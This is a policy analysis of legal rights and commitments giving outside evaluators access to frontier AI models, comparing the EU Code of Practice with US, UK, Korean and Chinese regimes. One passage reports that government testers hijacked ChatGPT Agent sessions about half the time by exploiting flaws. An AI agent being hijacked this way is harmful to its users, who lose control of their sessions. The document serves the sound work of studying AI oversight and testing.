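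These investigations may also determine how early the Commission can step in. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that it therefore doesn't cover incidents during testing. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But if the lawyers are right, the AI Office may have to wait until release to act on a thin outside evaluation, even if the evaluator complains during testing. The exemption would not help the signatory in the hypothetical case, because its model was already on the market.

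By early December, there was no public sign that the Commission had ordered access under Article 92 or required measures under Article 93. It had obtained access to Anthropic's most powerful model by September, but only after about three months, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Most of that wait probably fell before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to compel access, so the next request of this kind will be a better test of its powers.

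### Does the AI Office have enough people?

The Commission has enough staff to investigate a few cases well, but not to repeat every outside evaluation to check it. Stan's figure of 36 staff in the evaluation unit looks small for the work involved. Assigning a team as large as METR's at Anthropic to each of the seven frontier signatories would take up about half the unit, not counting the staff needed to read Model Reports and prepare legal cases.

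Contracted evaluators could help, but many of the best candidates also work with developers. For example, the 12-month rule on experts' contracts would require the Commission to weigh the agreements that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire have with OpenAI, even for a test of another company's model. In some cases, this would apply until at least early 2028. The rule does not exclude them automatically. Because so few people are qualified, Uuk had suggested accepting experts with recent industry ties until August 2028 and tightening the rules afterwards.

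The Commission must therefore choose between experienced evaluators, whom a developer will call biased, and less experienced ones, whom the developer will call incompetent. Mixed teams led by AI Office staff would be the best option, and the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

Scientific panel members add expertise more than working hours. They have already supplied questions for the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which is a good use of their expertise because they know what a developer might leave out. On 23 November, they discussed the scope of their first work on evaluations and each of the main risks. A panel member could explain in an afternoon why five days is too short for a cyber evaluation, but running a new evaluation would take weeks.

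More staff would not solve every problem. Martino Lena argues that developers still partly define the key terms of the rules the AI Office enforces. If each signatory decides what "adequate" access means, the office has to rebut a different argument in every case. Publishing its own minimum access requirements for common types of evaluation would save much of that work and make it harder for developers to claim they had misunderstood.

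In November 2026, three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations, market removal and fines where necessary. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers report about their evaluation results and use of computing power, because the strictest duties depend on the companies' own declarations. Even a few unannounced checks a year would help outside evaluators, because a signatory that knows the AI Office might repeat its cyber evaluation with a helpful-only version of the model has a good reason to let its own evaluator do so first.

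## Does the commitment work like a legal right of access?

The commitment does not work like a legal right of access. A statutory right normally specifies who holds it, who must respect it, how to claim it, and what the holder can do after a refusal. The Safety and Security chapter clearly places the duty on the signatory, but it entitles no particular evaluator to access, sets out only a minimal procedure, and provides no remedy for an evaluator the signatory refuses. Even a statutory right may not bring prompt access. Almost seven months after researchers could first apply for platform data under a comparable EU law, none had received any.

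### What signing does in law

Lawyers call this kind of arrangement co-regulation, because a statute sets the duties and a voluntary code supplies the detail. The legal scholar Gil Gasiola (2025), in *The GPAI Code of Practice*, expected the Code to serve as a benchmark under the AI Act even if some developers never signed. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, stresses that the Code creates no legally binding obligations. Both are right, because Article 55 of the AI Act binds the developer, and *Article 55.2* lets it rely on the Code as evidence that it complies.

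The Commission found on 1 August 2025 that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. That finding covers the Code's text, not any company's conduct. In their chapter, Samwald and colleagues also warn that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A signatory could therefore give evaluators everything in Appendix 3.5 and still breach Article 55, for instance by ignoring the evaluators' findings.

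Signing still has practical benefits. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) said it may treat commitments a company has implemented as a mitigating factor when setting fines. It will also focus enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code, which gives the AI Office a reason to ask about evaluators. The guidelines are not legally binding either, as the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explains, but they will guide enforcement. A signatory that had followed the Code closely could argue in court that the Commission had led it to expect lenient treatment, though the warning about conclusive evidence would weaken that argument.

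The original EU AI Act allowed the EU to give the Code general validity, which could have bound Meta, which did not sign it, as well as the signatories. The Digital Omnibus removed that power from Article 56 in 2026, and it now appears only in Recital 117, which is not binding. The EU can still adopt common rules if a code proves inadequate, but it would first have to reject the Code it endorsed.

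### Who is owed access?

The signatory must ensure that qualified outsiders test the model before release, but it chooses who they are. A firm that isn't chosen has no right to test the model, even if it would have done the job better.

After release, the signatory owes access to "an adequate number" of evaluators. Suppose 40 qualified teams apply and the signatory admits 10, when 20 would have been adequate. It should have admitted 10 more, but none of the 30 rejected teams can prove that it should have been one of them. Only the AI Office can insist that the signatory admit an adequate number.

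An evaluator whom the signatory has accepted is in a better position, because the chapter specifies which model versions the evaluator should get and what the signatory may not do to the evaluator. Even so, companies sign by sending a form to the AI Office, so their commitments are most naturally read as promises to the Commission.

### Can a rejected evaluator complain or sue?

Anyone can write to the AI Office, but only downstream companies have the formal right to complain about a model's developer. The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's amending regulation, puts the AI Office in charge of most AI systems that run on their developer's own model, such as a company's chatbot. It also lets the Office act on complaints under Article 85, which any person may file. This would help an evaluator who found that the chatbot broke a rule for AI systems. It is poorly suited to a complaint about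 refused access, because Article 55 concerns the underlying model.

If the AI Office ignored the letter, the evaluator could complain to the European Ombudsman, who examines maladministration by EU institutions but cannot overrule them. Getting an EU court to order an investigation would be much harder, since the Commission has wide discretion over which cases to pursue.

A lawsuit against the developer would probably fail as well. Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, so a rejected evaluator would struggle to show that the article gives them rights. Several European legal systems let a third party enforce a promise made for its benefit. But a court would have to find that the signatory and the Commission meant to create such a right, and the Code's stated purpose is to help companies demonstrate compliance to a regulator.

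Consumer law offers another route. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a company that advertises that it is bound by a code of conduct can be found to have misled consumers if it breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in that code. A consumer organisation might use this against a developer that promoted its chatbot as compliant with the Code while refusing all outside evaluators. It would have to show that the advertising was likely to affect consumers' decisions, and a commitment to "adequate" access is hard to verify. Even a successful case would not give the evaluator access to the model.

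There is no public record of a court ruling on any of these arguments.

### Could an evaluator enforce the promise not to retaliate?

The promise would probably work better as a defence than as the basis of a claim. Suppose a signatory accepts a university team under Measure 3.5, dislikes its paper, and sues it for breaking terms of service that forbid attacks on safeguards. The team could reply that the signatory had permitted the tests. It could also argue that a company may not punish conduct it publicly promised to tolerate. Many legal systems have such a principle, such as good faith or estoppel, though the details differ and the team may have to prove that it relied on the promise. The team should therefore keep its acceptance letter and a copy of the published criteria.

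Suppose the signatory closes the team's account instead. The team then needs a court to order the signatory to reopen it, so the team has to show that the promise is enforceable in its own right. That is a much weaker case without a contract.

An access agreement that copies the wording of Measure 3.5 would solve most of this. The team could sue on the agreement, which would normally stay in force even if the developer withdrew its signature from the Code. But a badly drafted agreement could leave the team worse off than having no agreement. Many commercial contracts contain a clause stating that the document is the entire agreement, and the developer could cite it to argue that its earlier public promises no longer count.

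Some evaluators may also have statutory protection. The chapter leaves the EU's whistleblower directive intact, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends that directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors as well as employees, so a paid evaluator who told the AI Office about a breach could probably rely on it. An academic with free API access might lack the work-related connection to the developer that the directive requires. The directive also protects disclosure to the public only in limited circumstances, whereas the Code's promise expressly covers publishing findings.

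### The code that X left

One voluntary EU code has already moved closer to law. Online platforms and advertisers agreed a Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018. In 2020, the Commission found that platforms applied the commitments inconsistently across companies and countries, and that it lacked the data and indicators to measure their effect properly. A stronger version followed in 2022, with more specific measures and regular reports.

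Twitter, now X, left the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation in May 2023. Leaving ended its commitments under that code but did not exempt it from the Digital Services Act, which began to apply to it three months later. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

In February 2025, the Commission and the national regulators endorsed the disinformation code as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, with effect from July. Signing remained voluntary, but the largest platforms' annual independent audits must now cover the commitments those platforms have signed. But companies could revise their commitments before the change took effect, and Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would drop those on fact-checking.

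An AI developer might react the same way if the EU tried to make Appendix 3.5 legally binding. The audit is the useful part of the precedent. Nobody outside the AI Office currently checks whether a signatory gave its evaluators adequate access, and an auditor could do so without removing the model from the developer's premises.

### A statutory route to platform data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act is the closest EU equivalent to a legal right of access for outside evaluators. It lets "vetted researchers" obtain non-public data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. The policy paper *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* calls this a significant shift from earlier arrangements, which no law governed.

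Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains that a national regulator checks the researcher's credentials and project, then sends the platform a "reasoned request" for data on the researcher's behalf. Coimisiún na Meán is the regulator in Ireland, where many of the platforms have their European base. Platforms may suggest how to provide the data, but under the European Union's detailed rules those suggestions do not bind the regulator.

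| | The Code | Article 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can get access | Evaluators whom the signatory selects | Researchers whom a regulator has vetted for a specific project |
| Who must provide it | Companies that have signed | Every very large platform and search engine |
| Who decides | The signatory | The regulator |
| Deadline for a decision | None | About 80 working days |
| If the company objects | It can refuse, and may have to justify this to the AI Office | It can request changes, go to mediation or appeal |
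| Penalty | None for breaking the Code; fines for breaking the AI Act | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

Article 40 is much stronger than the commitment on paper, but it started slowly. Researchers had filed almost 50 requests by 20 May 2026, and none had yet obtained access, according to an EU official quoted in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). The official said the process was improving as guidance developed. On 19 May, regulators had met the platforms to help launch the first requests (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026).

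DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) is one team's account of requesting data from TikTok. The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and received an answer on 19 February 2026. The application failed on five of seven counts. Among other things, the team had not proved its status as vetted researchers, said enough about its independence from commercial interests, or shown that it met the security and confidentiality requirements. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot for this procedure, so first-time applicants are unlikely to do better.

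The rejection still gave the team a list of reasons from a public authority, which a rejected evaluator may never get under the Code. The team could then correct the application or challenge the decision. Even after an approval, Mondaq's outline of the Irish procedure includes possible appeals by the platform, requests for amendments and mediation before any data is shared. A company with good lawyers could use these steps to delay access.

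### What companies did with their White House promises

Voluntary commitments with no enforcement have a mixed record. In 2023, the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight commitments on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and uses evidence from material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

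Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Eight of the 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had published enough to earn the point for testing by outsiders. Amazon and Microsoft, which have since signed the Code, missed that point. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that their red-teaming covered all the risks named in the commitment. Scores for third-party reporting, which includes rewards for outsiders who find flaws, averaged 34%.

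These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that tested thoroughly but published nothing would score zero, even though most of the commitments did not require publication. The paper also gives inconsistent averages for protecting model weights, 17% in one place and 23% in another, apparently because it counts Palantir as 0% in the first and 100% in the second. The researchers did not compare the companies with a group under a legal duty, and they note that there is little evidence yet on whether voluntary or mandatory rules work better.

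The advice was to make commitments precise, aim them at the right companies and let the public verify them. The Code does well on the first two. It specifically names chains of thought and helpful-only model versions, and its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It does much worse on public verification, because most of the evidence goes to the AI Office rather than to the public.

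### Would a right be better?

The first argument for a code is speed. The drafters finished the Code in about nine months, whereas researchers could not apply for data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act until almost three years after the Act entered into force in November 2022. The comparison is partly unfair, because frontier developers were already inviting external evaluators to test their models before the Code existed. But Article 40's timetable would clearly be too slow for model testing. The regulator's reply takes 80 working days, or 16 weeks, and a developer that releases a model every four weeks would launch four more in that time.

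A code can also go into technical detail and change as the technology does. If chains of thought become less informative, a revised Code could put more weight on activations without a new act of the European Parliament. This advantage is limited, because signatories can decline a revision and a statute can also leave technical detail to secondary rules, as Article 40 does.

The argument for a legal right is that companies change their minds about voluntary commitments. A developer has the strongest motive to abandon outside testing when a bad result would delay an expensive launch, which is also when the public most needs the test. Leaving the Code would bring extra scrutiny from the AI Office, but a company under enough commercial pressure might accept that. A statute would still bind a company that left the Code, as the Digital Services Act still bound X.

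A right of access for every qualified applicant would go too far, because it could oblige developers to give helpful-only versions to dozens of organisations, and the AI Office does not have the staff to vet them all. A narrower right would make more sense. The AI Office could approve a limited pool of evaluators in advance, and then would only need to decide quickly who tests each new model and on what terms. The Act would guarantee access and an appeal, and the Code would continue to specify the activations, the model versions and the 20 business days.

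A legal right of access would need new legislation, but better measurement of access would not. Article 56 of the EU AI Act already provides for codes to include key performance indicators "as appropriate", and the Safety and Security chapter has none for evaluators' access. The AI Office could ask each signatory how many evaluators applied, how many it accepted and how long it took to answer them. A signatory that had accepted none of 40 applicants would then be expected to explain why, even though none of them could take it to court.

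## How do other rules for frontier AI treat outside evaluation?

Most other rules for frontier AI let developers decide whether to use outside evaluators. California and New York require large developers to disclose how far outsiders were involved in assessing a model, but do not require outside involvement. The British and American governments test models themselves when developers agree to it. Illinois has required yearly independent audits since July 2026, and three proposals in the US Congress would go further.

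The table compares the Code with rules and arrangements that existed before mid-2026.

| Regime | Is outside evaluation required? | Who chooses the evaluator? | Depth of access | What is published? | Are evaluators protected? | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Yes, with two exemptions | Signatory | "Adequate", with a detailed list | Sometimes a summary | Yes, after release | Fines for breaking the AI Act, not the Code |
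| California, SB 53 | No | Developer | No rule | Extent of outsiders' involvement | No, only certain employees | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | Developer | No rule | Much the same as in California | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | The institute tests, if the developer agrees | Negotiated | Selected findings | Only by agreement | None |
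| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No | The centre tests, if the developer agrees | Negotiated | Selected findings | Only by agreement | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No | Company | No rule | How outsiders are involved, "if at all" | No | None |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | No | Developer | No rule | Nothing specific; results go to the ministry | No | Up to 30 million won for ignoring a corrective order |
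| China, generative AI rules | An assessment is, but the provider may do it | Provider; the regulator also runs tests | The service, plus technical explanations on request | Names of registered services | No | No registration; warnings or suspension |

### California asks for disclosure

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

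These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including their approach to using third parties to assess the risks and safeguards. They must also publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified model. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), that report summarises the risk assessments and their results, and describes the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement.

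A developer could lawfully report that it involved no outside evaluators. The law encourages outside evaluation mainly through reputational pressure, because such a report would look bad beside one from a rival that listed five evaluators.

Developers must also follow their own frameworks, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This gives developers a legal reason to keep their frameworks vague. A developer that promises every evaluator 20 business days and then gives one of them five has broken California law, but one that writes only that it "may" use outside evaluators can give them five days or none. This incentive may explain the wording of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI uses for both California and the EU.

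SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer might violate the law by describing a three-day test as a thorough outside evaluation, but not by limiting the test to three days.

California's legislature considered amendments that would have required developers to undergo yearly third-party audits of whether they followed their own safety protocols, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. The requirement would have started in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law contains no audit duty. The Code deals with the same shortage of outside evaluators by excusing a developer that searched properly and found none, which seems better than excusing every developer for years.

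*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without robust third-party verification, California will probably enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The pace of change is a good reason not to list specific tests in a statute, but a weaker reason not to require outside evaluation, since a statute can require it and leave the choice of tests open.

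### New York dropped its audits

As introduced, New York's RAISE Act would have required large developers to retain third-party auditors to verify compliance and send yearly reports to the state's attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final law does not include that requirement.

The governor signed further amendments on 27 March 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments*) that brought the act closer to California's. The act now uses the same two thresholds as California's, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

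The two laws are nearly the same for evaluators, and a developer can probably satisfy both with the same paragraph in a transparency report. The dropped audit duty would have made a real difference, because it would have given the attorney general evidence every year from someone other than the developer.

### Illinois requires audits

Illinois differs from the other two states with frontier AI laws by requiring independent audits. Under its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, large AI companies must have risk frameworks and yearly audits (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). The rest of the act follows the Californian and New York models. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes it as part of a push to build a national framework out of state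 laws while Congress fails to act.

The audits cover developers' safety practices, according to Edinger (2026) in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*. They differ from the external evaluations in Appendix 3.5. If a developer's framework calls for a hacking test before every release, an auditor can confirm from the records that the developer ran it each time. An external evaluator runs their own test and may find that the developer's was too easy.

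A yearly audit also comes too late for most releases. A developer that launches a model every four weeks will launch 13 between one audit and the next. But an auditor who looks at all 13 together could notice patterns that no single evaluator would, such as that outside testers never got more than three days, or that the developer compared each new model with whichever earlier model let it avoid outside testing.

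### Britain tests by agreement

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with its own technical staff, tests frontier models that developers voluntarily give it access to. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave the institute more access, including to raw chains of thought, than California or New York would require it to give anyone.

The institute has no legal right to more access than a developer offers, so a developer can keep the testing short or give no access before release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.1. A signatory of the Code that treated all its outside evaluators this way would at least have to explain its decision to the AI Office.

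### America has several testers and no duty

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, works in much the same way. It signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

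These tests can find serious faults. In 2025, CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Its testers could take control of a user's session about half the time by combining the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

An executive order in June 2026 then set up a second channel by telling the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access up to 30 days before public release. It also told them to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The order gives CAISI no role, as Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) points out, although CAISI had signed its latest agreements only weeks earlier.

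Section three of Trump's AI executive order states that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing or pre-clearance of new models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A developer can therefore legally refuse the government access, though refusing may be harder in practice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, think that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, American developers already face something close to a licensing requirement, but without published criteria or a right of appeal.

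### Six companies promise to hire an auditor

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord with President Trump. It describes four layers of control: measures to monitor models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that those measures work, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

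Trump called the safety commitments between the White House and major AI developers "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and that Trump told reporters it was very hard for somebody to come in and "get into these models" because they are so complex. His remark is at odds with the agreement, which depends on outsiders getting into the models.

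In December the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, have minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance by the same day. But no deadline applies to the auditors' work itself, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could therefore hire an auditor on time and not receive its first audit until 2028.

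Meta refused to sign the EU Code but has now agreed to an external auditor under the accord in Washington, so it evidently does not object to outside scrutiny as such. It may prefer a commitment that no regulator enforces. Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI have signed the Code but not the accord. Only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have made both commitments.

### The Seoul commitments

The accord resembles the older Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies, including Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks and to consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent evaluators or the companies' home governments. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments, academics and civil society were involved in assessing risks.

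California's disclosure rule is recognisably modelled on this, but it is set in statute and carries a penalty. The commitments set no testing period, gave evaluators no protection, and left each company to judge its own performance. Their lasting effect was probably to make it normal for companies to publish safety frameworks, which gave the drafters of later laws something to build on.

### South Korea and China

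South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 covers models above a compute threshold, which the government set at 10^26 operations alongside other criteria. Developers of these models must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the model's life, and have a system for responding to safety incidents. They must send the results to the science ministry. Like Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, Article 32 does not specify who should do the assessing, and South Korea has no equivalent of the Code to specify it.

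The ministry can investigate and order a developer to correct a breach. The maximum fine for ignoring the order is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. That amount would be too small to matter to a frontier developer, so the ministry has to rely on the order itself and on publicity.

China also checks AI services before release, but mostly for risks other than those the EU Code covers. Article 17 of its 2023 interim measures on generative AI requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The provider may do the assessment itself or commission an outside organisation. The accompanying technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the service must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions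 it ought to refuse. Local offices of the internet regulator then run their own tests before the service can be registered.

The list of risks in that standard begins with content that violates "core socialist values", then covers discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringements of personal rights. A chatbot that could help with a cyber attack could still pass, as long as it did not say anything forbidden. The process is therefore among the least informative in the table about dangerous capabilities, although it has the strictest permission requirements. It applies to services offered to the Chinese public, so a company that only puts model weights online for foreign users has little to file.

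### Three proposals in Congress

None of the following three proposals was law by early December 2026. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal (not law) | Who would test? | What could the government do? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards | Revised by Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
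| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need | Bill by Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards and block models that look unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft by two Democrats and one Republican |

The FRONTIER Act has changed considerably since the summer. The version that Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed on 23 July already included independent audits, but it would have set uniform national standards to avoid rules that differ by state, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte is not formally on the revised bill.

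The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious on outside evaluation. Government evaluators would test models before internal deployment and before release, which would close the gap the Code leaves for internal-only models. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The sponsors' statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), adds civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

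Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three but see a major problem with its timing. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the evaluators might not start work until September 2028. A developer that releases a model every four weeks would have released about 19 by then.

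### Should the testers be officials or private firms?

Government testers have an advantage over most private evaluators because they can use classified knowledge about nuclear weapons or foreign hackers. If a statute puts them inside the company, as the SAFE AI Act would, the developer also cannot replace them with more lenient testers.

Government evaluators have weaknesses too. Governments struggle to hire people who could earn far more at the companies they inspect, and their staff can be spread thin, as in the AI Office's 36-person evaluation unit. Their priorities can also shift with politics, as happened at CAISI in June. A government may want its own country's companies to win, which gives its testers a reason to be lenient with them and harsh with foreign competitors. Much of what the testers learn will also stay secret.

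Private evaluators can be more specialised and publish more, and there can be several of them with different views. However, they depend on the companies they test. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills rely on private verification organisations, and it matters a great deal who would choose them. If each developer can pick its own verifier and approval depends on the result, developers will look for the verifier most likely to give a favourable result. Having a regulator assign verifiers to models would avoid this.

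A sensible division would have private firms do routine evaluations and officials handle classified subjects and spot checks. The EU already has parts of this, since the Commission can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It lacks a rule that stops signatories from choosing all their own evaluators.

### Can one evaluation serve several regimes?

Outside evaluators can test frontier models before release, at least to some extent. In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before their release.

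A developer could use one outside evaluation under five sets of rules. Suppose it hires an independent security firm in March 2027 to test a new model's hacking ability, and gives the firm 20 business days, a helpful-only version of the model and raw chains of thought. The developer sends the firm's report to the AI Office with its Model Report. The developer also describes the firm's involvement in one paragraph of a transparency report, which covers California and New York. The Illinois auditor and the auditor hired under the White House accord both use the evaluation as evidence that the developer followed its framework.

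An agreement that lets the evaluation firm speak to the AI Office but to no other authority would prevent the firm from answering the Illinois auditor's questions. Developers should settle this before the test begins, ideally with a clause that lets evaluators discuss their work with any regulator or auditor who has a duty to keep it confidential.

In some places the demands do not match:

- *Risks.* California's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyber attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The Code also covers a model that helps a human attacker, and it adds harmful manipulation, which SB 53 leaves out. A test designed for California could miss both.
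- *Independence.* The accord asks for an "independent" auditor without a definition comparable to the Code's. A consultancy with large contracts at the same company might do for the White House and fail in Brussels.
- *Secrecy.* If an American agency runs a classified hacking test, the developer may be legally unable to pass on the results. The AI Office would then receive a Model Report with the most relevant finding missing, and the signatory would still need another evaluator for that risk.
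- *Time.* A 30-day window for the US government contains 20 to 22 business days, about as long as the Code's example for an outside evaluation. A developer that ran the two one after the other would add a month to its schedule, so it will want to run them together, with the same engineers supporting both.

The Chinese assessment is the hardest to combine with other evaluations because it mainly measures whether the public service refuses the requests it should. Evaluators under the Code need a helpful-only version of the model, which would fail the Chinese test because it is built not to refuse.

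A developer that sells in all these places would do best to plan its evaluations around the Code, which has the most demanding rules on access, and then meet any additional requirements in the other rules. If it planned around California's rules first, it would have a disclosure that satisfies the attorney general but perhaps no evaluation.

### Where the Code asks for more, and where for less

The Code's provisions for evaluators go much further than those of any other regime in force. Only the Code lists activations and helpful-only versions, suggests a minimum testing period, or includes a commitment that the company will not sue researchers for publishing. The Code also calls for a test of the model itself before release, whereas the Illinois audit and the White House accord mainly check whether a company's controls work.

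The Code requires less public disclosure than California's SB 53. SB 53 requires large developers to state publicly, for every new frontier model, how far outside evaluators were involved. Signatories of the Code have to publish a summary only in some cases, and the summary need not name the evaluators. European readers may therefore learn more about an outside evaluation from a developer's California disclosure than from anything the Code requires.

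The Code is also weaker than SB 53 on models that companies use only internally, because it can miss them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the law requires frameworks to cover catastrophic risk from internal use. Large developers must also regularly send summaries of their assessments of this risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services. However, SB 53 does not require outsiders to take part in those assessments, whereas the Code provides for independent testing of the models it covers.

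The sanctions are harder to rank. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of up to €600 million under the AI Act and up to $1 million per violation in California. But California's attorney general only has to show that the company broke its published framework, whereas the Commission has to prove a breach of Article 55. A company that broke a specific promise about evaluators' testing time might well be more likely to be fined in California, even though the fine there is smaller.
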